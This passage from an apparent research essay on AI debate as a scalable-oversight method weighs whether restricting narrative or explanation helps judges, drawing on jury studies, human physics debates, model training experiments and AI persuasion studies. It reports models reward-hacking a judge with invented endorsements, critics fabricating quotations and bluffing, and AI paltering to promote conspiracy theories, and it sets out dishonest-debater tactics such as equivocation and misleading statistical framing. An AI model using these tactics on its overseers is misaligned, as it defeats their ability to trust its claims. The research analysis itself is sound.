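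Completeness and plausibility are less reliable signs of truth. Real evidence has gaps, particularly about motives, and an honest debater who doesn't know why someone acted has to admit it. A liar can suggest a motive that makes the story feel complete, and can choose whichever sequence of events seems most typical.

A ban on narrative does particular harm when the truth is unusual. According to Hastie and Pennington, many jurors associate the word "kidnapping" with a stolen child, a ransom note and a handover of money, and they convict less often when a kidnapping does not fit this pattern. A judge given only bare claims would probably fill the gaps with the usual pattern. In such cases, the honest side needs narrative more than the dishonest side does, because it has to replace a story the judge already has.

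Plausibility also depends on the judge's own experience. Hastie suggests that Black Americans were more willing than white Americans to accept the Simpson defense's story of a racist detective planting evidence, because more of them had experienced police misconduct or heard about it from others. If he is right, the same story could seem plausible to one debate judge and far-fetched to another, whether or not it is true.

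Sometimes only the false account makes a good story. Suppose a man takes a herbal remedy on the sixth day of a cold and feels well on the eighth. "The remedy cured him" has a problem, an action and a happy ending. The better explanation, that most colds clear up within about ten days whatever people take, is a statistic rather than a sequence of events. Here a ban on narrative would weaken the dishonest side more, although that side could still state the two dates in order and let the judge draw the wrong conclusion.

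A dishonest debater who lacks a good story may do best to tell none. Hastie reports an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which a weak defense story led to more convictions than no defense story. Defense lawyers can choose not to offer a story because the law requires them only to raise doubt. A dishonest debater who has to defend a particular wrong answer is in a harder position, because the honest debater can ask what sequence of events would make that answer true. If narrative were banned, the dishonest debater could cite the rules and refuse to answer.

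### What a bare admission leaves out

In American courts, a defendant can offer to stipulate a fact, which means admitting it formally so that the prosecution need not prove it. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), Justice David Souter, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, described what a jury may lose when a stipulation replaces evidence. Testimony and physical objects can satisfy the formal definition of a crime, but together they also tell "a colorful story with descriptive richness". He wrote that as this narrative builds, it sustains jurors' willingness to draw the inferences that an honest verdict requires. A bare admission may establish one fact and still leave jurors without the connections they need to judge what a person did and intended. A debate judge who receives ten separate claims could lack the same kind of connections.

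Even so, the defendant won. Old Chief was charged with possessing a gun after a felony conviction, and offered to admit the conviction so that the jury would not hear about the earlier crime. NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, complained that prosecutors in such cases had used lurid details of old offenses to show jurors what a bad person the defendant was. The Court decided that the admission was enough, because the charge required only that a conviction existed and the story behind it could add little except prejudice.

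This suggests that a ban on narrative does least harm when the disputed fact is separate from the rest of the events. *Pretending to Upset the Balance*, Kidd's commentary on the case, compares a bare fact to an election result, which interests voters less than the story of the campaign. But a judge needs only the vote count to decide who won, and needs the story only if the question is why. However, Souter's argument is a lawyer's view of how juries think, and the opinion contains no measurement of whether stories make their verdicts more accurate.

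### Stories against statistics

Persuasion researchers have measured the effects of stories many times, mostly with messages about health. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that compared a single story with a message of reasons and evidence. The stories influenced people's attitudes and intentions more, both immediately and at a later follow-up, but the two kinds of message did not differ in their effect on beliefs.

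Two other reviews compared stories with statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), which covers health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories made people perceive more risk and feel readier to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as whether the figures were local.

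A debate judge usually has to form a belief about which answer is right, and stories were no better than the alternatives at shaping beliefs. For a question such as "Does this drug lower blood pressure?", a ban on narrative might therefore do little harm to either side's case. The ban would probably matter more if the judge had to recommend an action, for example by advising a patient whether to take the drug.

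These results seem to conflict with the large effect in the Johnson experiment, but the tasks were very different. A health leaflet usually makes one simple point, which a reader can follow without a story. Pennington and Hastie's students had to make sense of 100 sentences whose meanings depended on one another. Narrative probably helps more when a judge has more evidence to connect.

The reviews also don't compare true messages with false ones, so they can't separate *h* from *d*. They do suggest how a false story might escape criticism. Oschatz and Marker explain that people normally resist open persuasion by thinking of counterarguments, and researchers assume that people absorbed in a story do this less. Their review found that absorption partly explained stories' immediate effects. In a debate, the opponent supplies the counterarguments, which should limit the damage if the judge pays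 attention to them.

### Detective stories with two tellers

Both sides told a story in the debates Liu and colleagues used to test manipulative styles. In each debate, about one of four detective puzzles, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each first set the scene with true facts that suited its side, then made its accusation, and finally replied to the other. The judges never saw the original puzzle. The estimated shift towards the manipulated side was similar for all four styles, from 7.1 points for logical fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. Narrative was not one of the styles tested, because every debate contained it.

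The judges named the culprit only slightly more than half the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Liu and colleagues had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of each puzzle most often believed guilty. Still, two competing stories and a round of rebuttals did not help these judges find the truth. That fits the idea that narrative's advantages cancel out when both sides use it.

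The judges also could not reliably notice manipulation. In manipulated debates, 55% reported biased argument, compared with 49% in debates where nobody had added any. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit, presumably because some had rejected a manipulative argument that supported the right answer.

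Speaking order seemed to matter more than any style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 judgments of debates without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. Perhaps judges took the first description of the scene as the story and fitted everything else into it.

But the honest side spoke first in every debate about two of the puzzles and second in every debate about the other two. If the puzzles where it spoke first were easier, the same difference would appear even if order had no effect. With only four puzzles, this is a serious possibility. A designer could deal with a real order effect by running each debate twice and swapping the speaking order, but a ban on narrative wouldn't help.

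The result that most favors restricting debaters comes from the explanations that 242 of the judges gave for their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for the rest (86 of 186). Judges who relied on a suspect's opportunity were right 41% of the time, and those who relied on suspicious behavior were right 29% of the time. A rule allowing only bare claims and evidence would keep physical evidence, whereas opportunity and behavior are typical material for a story about someone's guilt.

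In a puzzle about a stolen diamond necklace, for example, heel marks in the carpet were an important physical clue. The dishonest side could point out that a colonel's baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 found the culprit. Only 2 of the 13 who relied on opportunity did, and many of those 13 had the colonel's pockets in mind.

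However, this is only a correlation, because judges weren't assigned a kind of evidence to consider. Better judges may have chosen the physical clues, or the clues may have been more prominent in easier puzzles. The second explanation accounts for much of the difference. All but 3 of the 56 judges who cited physical evidence were judging the two puzzles that people found easiest. Within those two puzzles, judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 61% for the other judges, which cuts the gap from 31 points to 16.

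The remaining gap comes entirely from the necklace puzzle. In the other easy puzzle, about a missing quarterback, 63% of judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 76% of the others. Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from manipulation either. In the manipulated debates, judges who relied on it chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdicts.

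## Short claims and word limits: what happened when debates were tightened

Two research teams limited the length and structure of debaters' arguments, rather than banning a kind of content such as narrative, and described how their debates changed. In 2019, one team had people argue about physics, and in 2026 the other trained an AI model to argue about mathematics.

### Free debates about physics

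In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues looked for rules that would let someone who knows little physics reward experts for correct answers instead of convincing ones. In their debates, people who understood the physics played both the honest and the dishonest debater. The questions, including the one about the ice cube with the air bubble, came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky conceptual puzzles that need little calculation.

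The team chose physics because judges would find its concepts more unfamiliar and confusing than those in the debates about texts that they had also tried. They avoided questions with one simple, decisive argument, and questions that people can answer only by observation. A question about the odd behavior of slinkies, the coiled spring toys, caused trouble. Videos show clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could convincingly explain why. Barnes and colleagues didn't expect debate to work when a debater could only point to evidence. Their findings therefore apply mainly to questions that need explaining, and the objection to a ban is about those same questions.

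At first, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and to compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read nothing and workers who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second comparison could have shown whether a debate is better than one explanation that nobody contradicts. But the workers hurried, and even smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

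The team then dropped the comparison and instead aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and for dishonest answers to seem fundamentally disadvantaged to everyone involved. This target was quicker to check, so the team could revise the rules more often. But it never published a comparison of accuracy between free text and the stricter formats that followed, and its evidence consists of descriptions of how debates went wrong.

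In free text, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or complain that it was too vague. In one debate about floating ice, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges found it hard to remember which objections the debaters had answered. The two sides often repeated their best points in slightly different words instead of narrowing the dispute.

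The dishonest side also often took control of what Barnes and colleagues call the "narrative flow" and steered the debate away from the weak parts of its case. Sometimes it broke the problem down wrongly, then made statements that were each true but misleading within that framework. The debates seemed to go worse when the honest side could only attack such a case than when it presented one of its own. A ban on narrative would not have prevented this steering, because a debater can change the subject in short, factual sentences without telling a story.

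### Two to four claims at a time

To stop the dodging, the team made the debate focus on one disputed claim at a time. Each round worked like this:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both support their side with two to four smaller claims, which they write at the same time. The statement they defend and its support share a limit of 250 characters.
2. Each debater may object to the other's claims, or to the way the claims fit together, using up to 250 characters in total.
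3. The debaters concede or challenge each objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. Challenging one means risking the whole debate on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. In the team's tests, the dishonest debater chose which one, to make the test harder for the honest side.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That decision settles the whole debate.

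Both sides wrote at the same time so that neither would gain an advantage by going first or last. Each had to present a case and attack the other's, so the dishonest side could no longer set the framework alone.

The experimenters also told judges that one debater was completely honest, so a judge who found clear evidence of a lie could decide the debate on that basis. If both debaters accepted a claim, the judge could take it as true. Using these rules is easier than weighing two arguments about unfamiliar physics.

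The rules limited length but did not ban any of the five devices, so they restricted content less than a rule allowing only bare claims and evidence would. A debater could use an analogy if it fitted into 250 characters, and two to four supporting claims could form a small explanation.

### When one phrase has two meanings

Another problem with the stricter format was that debaters often needed concepts the judge didn't know and couldn't define them in 250 characters. The dishonest side could then claim to have meant whatever suited the current round.

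Barnes and colleagues describe the trick as an argument from *X* to *Y*, in which *X* has two meanings. Under the first meaning, *X* is true but does not imply *Y*, while under the second, it implies *Y* but is false. The dishonest debater defends the first meaning when the honest debater disputes *X*, and switches to the second when the honest debater disputes the step from *X* to *Y*.

This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, or the ice and the air together. To see why this matters, suppose that 100 grams of ice surrounds a bubble of 20 cubic centimetres that lies entirely below the surface. Water fills the hole when the air escapes:

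| | Ice below the surface | Air below the surface | Total water displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air escapes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After the air escapes | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The ice alone displaces more water than before, but the total stays the same and nothing overflows. A dishonest debater can defend the first fact in one round and rely on a false claim about the total in another.

The phrase has other meanings too. "Displacement" can refer to water or to air. The "weight" that causes it can mean either mass times gravity or the force with which the ice presses down, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air helps hold the ice up. The team considered these concepts relatively easy for judges and expected ambiguity to be a much worse problem with less familiar concepts.

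The honest side can point out the switch. Barnes and colleagues suggest replying with a description of how the opponent used the claim earlier and how the opponent is defending it now. That reply takes 222 characters, nearly the whole allowance for a round, and the judge has to keep two rounds in mind to follow it. The team found that such replies sometimes worked, but not reliably. They couldn't solve the problem by telling judges to punish vagueness either, because honest debaters also had too little space to define their terms.

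Here a restriction took away something that the honest side needed more than the dishonest side did. The character limit was only partly responsible. Focusing the debate on one claim at a time made the problem worse, because a claim taken alone often loses the context that made its meaning clear. Free text had not worked reliably either, so the case doesn't show that removing the limit would have raised the judges' accuracy.

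### Questioning a copy of the opponent

The team's main remedy was cross-examination. A debater picks something the opponent said earlier and questions a copy of the opponent saved just after that statement. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the latest challenge. The debater can question a moderate number of copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge, so most of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

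In the iceberg debate, the honest side could ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air below the waterline, or only the ice. What it should do next depends on the answer:

- If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest side disputes the step to the overflow, because the total amount of displaced water need not increase.
- If they usually answer "the ice and the air", it disputes the claim that all of this sinks lower, because the air escapes.
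- If they refuse to answer or reject both meanings, it rephrases the question and then shows the judge how evasive the opponent has been.

If the copies contradict one another, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. The dishonest side must therefore either settle on an argument with a flaw in a known place or risk being caught contradicting itself.

An example with prime numbers shows the same trap more simply. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It could defend this total by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first count is right, but the second is right only if "between" includes 5. When the honest side asks a copy of the dishonest debater to define "between", the copy says the numbers must be greater than 5. That leaves only 7, so the second count is false. If the copy had included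 5, the honest side could have objected that both counts include 5, so they can't be added to get the total.

A second, smaller remedy let debaters number a piece of text and cite it later by that number. This saved space, and the judge could trust that the number referred to the exact words.

In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that a judge with limited time can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check. The opponent could ask a copy of the dishonest debater about any detail of its argument, so the debater is in effect committed to every detail, even though the argument is far too long to write down.

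People can't save copies of themselves, so the experimenters used a substitute. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to that round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. This relied on their good faith. The team also designed a version in which each debater had a partner who left the room and could later answer without knowing what had happened, but had not tested it. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, Beth Barnes said that questioning saved copies had made the method seem much more promising. Barnes and colleagues reported encouraging examples but did not report that judges had reached the 90% target.

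Cross-examination can replace part of an explanation with evidence. "The opponent said that this meant only the ice" is a short claim that a quotation supports, and a rule allowing only bare claims would permit it. But someone must still explain to the judge why the total displacement is what matters. A judge who doesn't know what displacement is will learn little from finding out which kind the opponent meant. Cross-examination also doesn't help when an argument is too large for either debater to find the flaw.

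### A critic that wrote too much

In experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues studied a different kind of debate, in which one AI model learned two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller, weaker model judged whether the final answer was right, and did not learn from the exchange. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes supported the solver, the solver earned 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic could reason privately without a length limit, and the judge saw only what they presented.

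The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because they wanted to imitate tasks that have no answer key. The judge alone could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon surpassed the judge.

For comparison, the team also trained a solver without a critic. Its accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge kept giving it higher scores. It had learned to add text in which an imaginary critic or judge approved of the solution. Nearly all its solutions contained such text by 60% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

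In one problem, a boss gives a secretary nine letters over the day, always putting the newest on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top letter next. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The solver answered 128 and wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, a critic, took no part in that run. The solver had wrongly assumed that letter 9 always arrives straight after lunch, but it could also arrive later, or the secretary could already have typed it. The correct count is 704, but the judge accepted 128. A ban on explanation would not have excluded the invented endorsement, because it was a false claim with no explanation attached.

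Adding a critic did not help at first. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long responses and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team. The critic also had the advantage of seeing the solution first, so it could tailor its objections.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up instead of falling. These are the highest accuracies on problems that the model had not seen in training:

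| How the solver earned its reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge read only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge read the solution and a short critique | 74.7% |
| The researchers compared the answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The two-point difference is small, and its margin of error is probably larger than published, because the calculation treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more in practice that accuracy did not fall later in training, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop at the right moment.

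The 150-word limit applied to critiques but not to the original solution, so the side that had to take the judge through an unfamiliar proof could write as much as it needed. Kenton and colleagues did not test what would have happened if the solver had been held to the same limit.

### What fits into a hundred words

A critique of at most 100 words was enough to settle one debate about a maths problem. In the problem, three positive numbers multiply to 1, and their sum plus the sum of their reciprocals is 8. The solver had to find the smallest possible product of those two sums. It worked out that the three numbers must add up to at least 3.62, assumed that they could add up to exactly 3.62, and calculated the answer from that. The critic replied that no three such numbers add up to 3.62, because the equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution instead of three. The judge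 checked this and ruled against the solver.

The critique was an explanation, since it identified the false assumption and showed why the final answer depended on it. It fit within the word limit because the judge already knew the mathematics. The judge then wrote several pages of algebra, and the critique mainly showed it where to look. Someone who had never seen a cubic equation would have needed far more help.

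A judge that can check the calculation itself can also reject a bad critique. In another transcript, the solver correctly found the two numbers that made three logarithms form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the same multiple of the one before. The critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself about a special case. The judge repeated the calculation, found that the solver had handled the case properly, and accepted the solution.

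Kenton and colleagues worry that word limits keep the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, and they add in an article about the work that the judge may therefore miss such errors. None of their runs measures this effect. The runs with 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peak accuracy, so the team published only a combined result. Since tripling the critic's space made no obvious difference, the loss may be small within that range. But with little more than one run for each limit, the team could easily have missed a modest effect. The runs without a limit don't provide a useful comparison, because the critic used its freedom to exploit the judge.

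A longer limit may have given the critic more room for rhetoric as well as explanation. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable. The limits kept critics from overwhelming the judge but did not make them argue well. Critics still wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of some supposedly catastrophic flaw. They also learned to complain about ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. This sometimes won them a few of the eight votes, but seldom a majority.

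A misleading critic was a much smaller problem for the team than it would be where people rely on the verdict itself. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defense lawyer, who should attack a solution as hard as possible whether or not it is correct. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to produce correct solutions.

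A rise in the solver's accuracy is not enough to conclude that judges can tell good arguments from bad ones, because a solver can improve while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment that another team ran at about the same time. There too, the solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. That team used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (somewhat under 600 words), which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to weaken the model artificially. Because the two experiments also used different models and problems, comparing them can't show whether a tighter limit on critiques would have prevented the exploitation.

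### When the judge needs more help

The judge in the main experiment could often solve the problem without the critic. To find out what happens when it can't, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then gave much less protection. The critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

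The team then let the solver reply to the critique, also within a word limit. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as in the main experiment. A second chance to explain, even a short one, was therefore valuable when the judge could not work out the answer, though it had brought no advantage with the stronger judge.

In one of these debates, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a step that used calculus, without saying what was wrong with it. The solver replied that the calculation was standard, explained its purpose and repeated what followed from it. The judge accepted the solution, which was correct. But the solver also used the extra turn for rhetoric, answering the critic's capital letters with capitals and accusations of its own. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative argument for additional turns, but admit that neither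 side behaved as they had hoped.

The benefit seems to conflict with *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in which removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference. But that paper measured how rebuttals changed a judge's score, while Kenton and colleagues measured what a model learned over a long period of training. As a critic gets better at bluffing during training, the solver has more to rebut.

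The invented quotations also show that a rule limiting debaters to claims and evidence would work only if judges could check quotations. A tool like the one Khan and colleagues gave their judges could have exposed the invented ones. Without such a tool, requiring debaters to quote evidence may only make false quotations more persuasive.

Another experiment tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge. The researchers froze the solver and used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. In the first, the critic earned its reward by deciding for itself whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, it earned its reward only if it persuaded the judge of the truth, which meant defending right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones, and it made slow progress.

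So the critic was able to learn which solutions were right, but had much more trouble getting the judge to agree. People who object to a ban would expect something similar, since they think knowing the truth is not enough when the judge can't follow it. However, the researchers don't know why it happened. The judge's votes may have been too random for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have stuck to its first opinion. The researchers did not vary how much the critic could write in this experiment, so we can't tell whether more space for explanation would have helped. The two rewards also measure different things, and the team warns against comparing them directly.

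### Length, structure and kind of content

Neither team banned explanation, analogy or the other devices, so neither case directly tests a ban. The cases are still useful, because a limit on length, a required structure and a ban on some kinds of content can fail in different ways.

A length limit mostly affects arguments that need many words. The misleading comparison between air leaving the ice and a bather leaving the tub takes 113 characters, less than half the limit Barnes and colleagues set for a round. The best reply, that the air weighs almost nothing, is even shorter, so the limit favors neither side in that exchange. It favors the dishonest side when a claim takes a few words to make and a paragraph to refute, as with the iceberg's displacement. The limits in the mathematics debates worked better, probably because the critic could point to a single step and the judge could check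 it.

Structure can make up for some of this. Rounds that focus on one claim make dodging harder, and questioning earlier copies of a debater makes it harder to change the meaning of a word. But structure can also make results worse. In a separate experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues required the solver to divide its solution into numbered steps with a character limit on each, expecting small steps to be easier for the judge to check. The solver reached a lower peak accuracy than one that could write freely, and later exploited the judge more severely.

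This experiment is the closest either team came to requiring short claims from the side that had to explain something. The researchers suspect that the format took up some of the model's capacity for mathematics, which would mean it hurt the writer as well as the reader. They didn't study the transcripts in detail, so this is a guess. The main reason to use numbered steps is to let an opponent attack them, and this experiment had no opponent.

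The team also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking it to choose the better one, again without a critic. They hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one look less convincing. But the comparison did not make up for having no critic to explain what was wrong with a solution. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

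The kind of content is the hardest of the three to control. In the interview with Filan, Barnes suggested that designers could "taboo certain styles or types of arguments", such as political ones or harmful rhetoric. Separate monitors could look out for anything suspicious, and the debaters could debate whether an argument used a dubious method of persuasion. Barnes did not propose banning explanation or analogy.

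Instructing debaters to follow a ban is not enough, because training can override the instruction. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" by confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. They told others to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. After training, both groups rarely conceded anything and often complained about trivial points, because the reward encouraged this. Similarly, solvers told to give wrong answers eventually solved the problems about as well as other solvers, because correct solutions were an easier way to win.

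The critic kept to the word limit because each extra word reduced its reward, and a computer can count words without understanding them. Counting can't distinguish an analogy from a claim, or an explanation from a list of facts in a helpful order. Designers who wanted to enforce a ban on analogies in training would need a person or another AI model to decide what counts as one, and debaters would learn to exploit those decisions too.

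To test a ban on its own, researchers would have to keep length and structure the same. They could give both debaters 100 words and the same number of turns, allow explanation and analogy in half the debates, and compare how often judges chose correctly. They would need questions that judges can't solve for themselves, because a judge who already knows the mathematics may need little more than a pointer to the mistake.

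## Misleading with true claims and quotations alone

Even if designers could enforce a ban on all five devices and a fact-checker removed every false statement, a dishonest debater could still use true claims and genuine quotations. The objection's last premise is that claims and evidence don't make up for what the honest side loses. Whether that is true depends partly on what the dishonest side can do with the same claims and evidence.

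### A choice between two hospitals

Suppose two AIs debate which of two hospitals, North or South, is safer for an operation. North is safer, but the debater defending South can argue its case without making a false statement.

A debater can mislead by selecting the evidence. If South had the better survival rate in three of the past twelve months, the debater can name those three and leave out the other nine.

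A quotation can mislead by stopping too soon. Suppose an inspector wrote, "Deaths at North were alarmingly high until 2019 but are now the lowest in the region," and a dishonest debater quotes only "Deaths at North were alarmingly high". The tool that Khan and colleagues gave their judges would mark this quotation as genuine, because the words appear in the report. The honest side can correct the false impression with evidence alone, by quoting the rest of the sentence.

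A misleading breakdown of the problem is harder to undo. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters sometimes made true statements within a framework that was wrong, and the same can happen with survival figures:

| | Routine operations | Difficult operations | All operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 99 of 100 survived (99%) | 810 of 900 survived (90%) | 909 of 1,000 survived (90.9%) |
| South | 873 of 900 survived (97%) | 80 of 100 survived (80%) | 953 of 1,000 survived (95.3%) |

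The debater splits the question into "How many of North's patients survive?" and "How many of South's?", and truthfully answers 90.9% and 95.3%. But if the patients are otherwise alike, both routine and difficult cases have a better chance at North. North's overall survival rate is lower only because it takes most of the difficult cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Under the ban, the honest side could state every number in the table but not explain why the last column misleads. A judge unfamiliar with the paradox would see true figures supporting each hospital.

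The debater can also mislead by listing many true claims, such as that South has newer scanners, more nurses per bed and shorter waiting lists. A 100-word turn holds about sixteen claims of six words each, and an honest debater who answered every one at the same length would have no room left to argue for North. A ban on explanation may make this worse, because claims without reasons are shorter and more of them fit into a turn.

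### Persuading people with facts

The largest study of how AI persuades people suggests that a rule allowing only claims and evidence would still permit AI's most persuasive method. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

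Each model received one of eight instructions. Told only to be as persuasive as it could, a model moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6. The table compares all eight, with the number of checkable claims per conversation in the final experiment:

| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic instruction | Claims per conversation |
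|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.29 points | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Use rhetoric from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Be as persuasive as you can (basic) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

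Storytelling was almost exactly as persuasive as the basic instruction, although its effect ranged from −0.80 to +0.75 across experiments. A ban on narrative would apparently have reduced these models' persuasiveness very little. However, the instructions only told models what to emphasize. A model presenting facts could also explain them, so the 10.6 points don't measure how persuasive facts are on their own.

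Instructions that produced more claims were generally, but not always, more persuasive. Models that told people how many others agreed with them made about twelve claims per conversation but were no more persuasive than models given the basic instruction, so the content of the claims evidently matters too.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The team also had smaller models draft several replies and send the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

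The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. So a debater may lose little persuasive power by sticking to the truth, at least on political questions, where both sides usually have plenty of true facts to cite.

### Holding an AI to human speed

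Volume may also explain why AI systems can beat expert human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, but AI systems moved them 4.6 points more.

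The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. When they also made a version of the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The coached debaters tied with this version (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7).

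This favors limiting length over banning kinds of content, although the experiment changed the AI's speed and message length together. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims. People also seemed unable to notice falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

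Equal length limits would keep either side in a debate from winning merely by writing more, but they don't help a judge who can't tell which claims matter. The dishonest side can still fill its space with true claims that have little to do with the question, and the honest side then has to choose which ones to answer.

### Requiring every claim to be true

A rule against false claims can hurt the dishonest side much more than the honest one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. In three experiments with versions of GPT-4o, belief on a 100-point scale changed as follows:

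| Model and instruction | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard model, lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard model, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When lying was allowed, arguing for a conspiracy theory was about as persuasive as arguing against it. The instruction to be accurate reduced the effect of arguing for it by roughly two-thirds, but hardly changed the effect of arguing against it.

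Part of this drop would probably not occur in a debate. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it failed to, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. A debater that has learned to win with whichever answer it must defend would be less likely to change sides. When the accurate model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect.

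The researchers attribute the rest to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The AI could emphasize suggestive facts, leave out context or put two true claims side by side so that they implied something false. When lying was allowed, the standard model still raised belief by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of its conversations, close to its overall average. In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false. These models differ in many ways, but the comparison gives no sign that more lies make a case more persuasive.

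These results seem to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that inventing information added nothing. The difference is probably because political positions usually have more real evidence behind them than false conspiracy theories do. A truth requirement should therefore protect judges best when the wrong answer has few true facts in its favor. When it has many, as South does in the hospital debate, debaters will mislead judges mostly by choosing which true facts to present.

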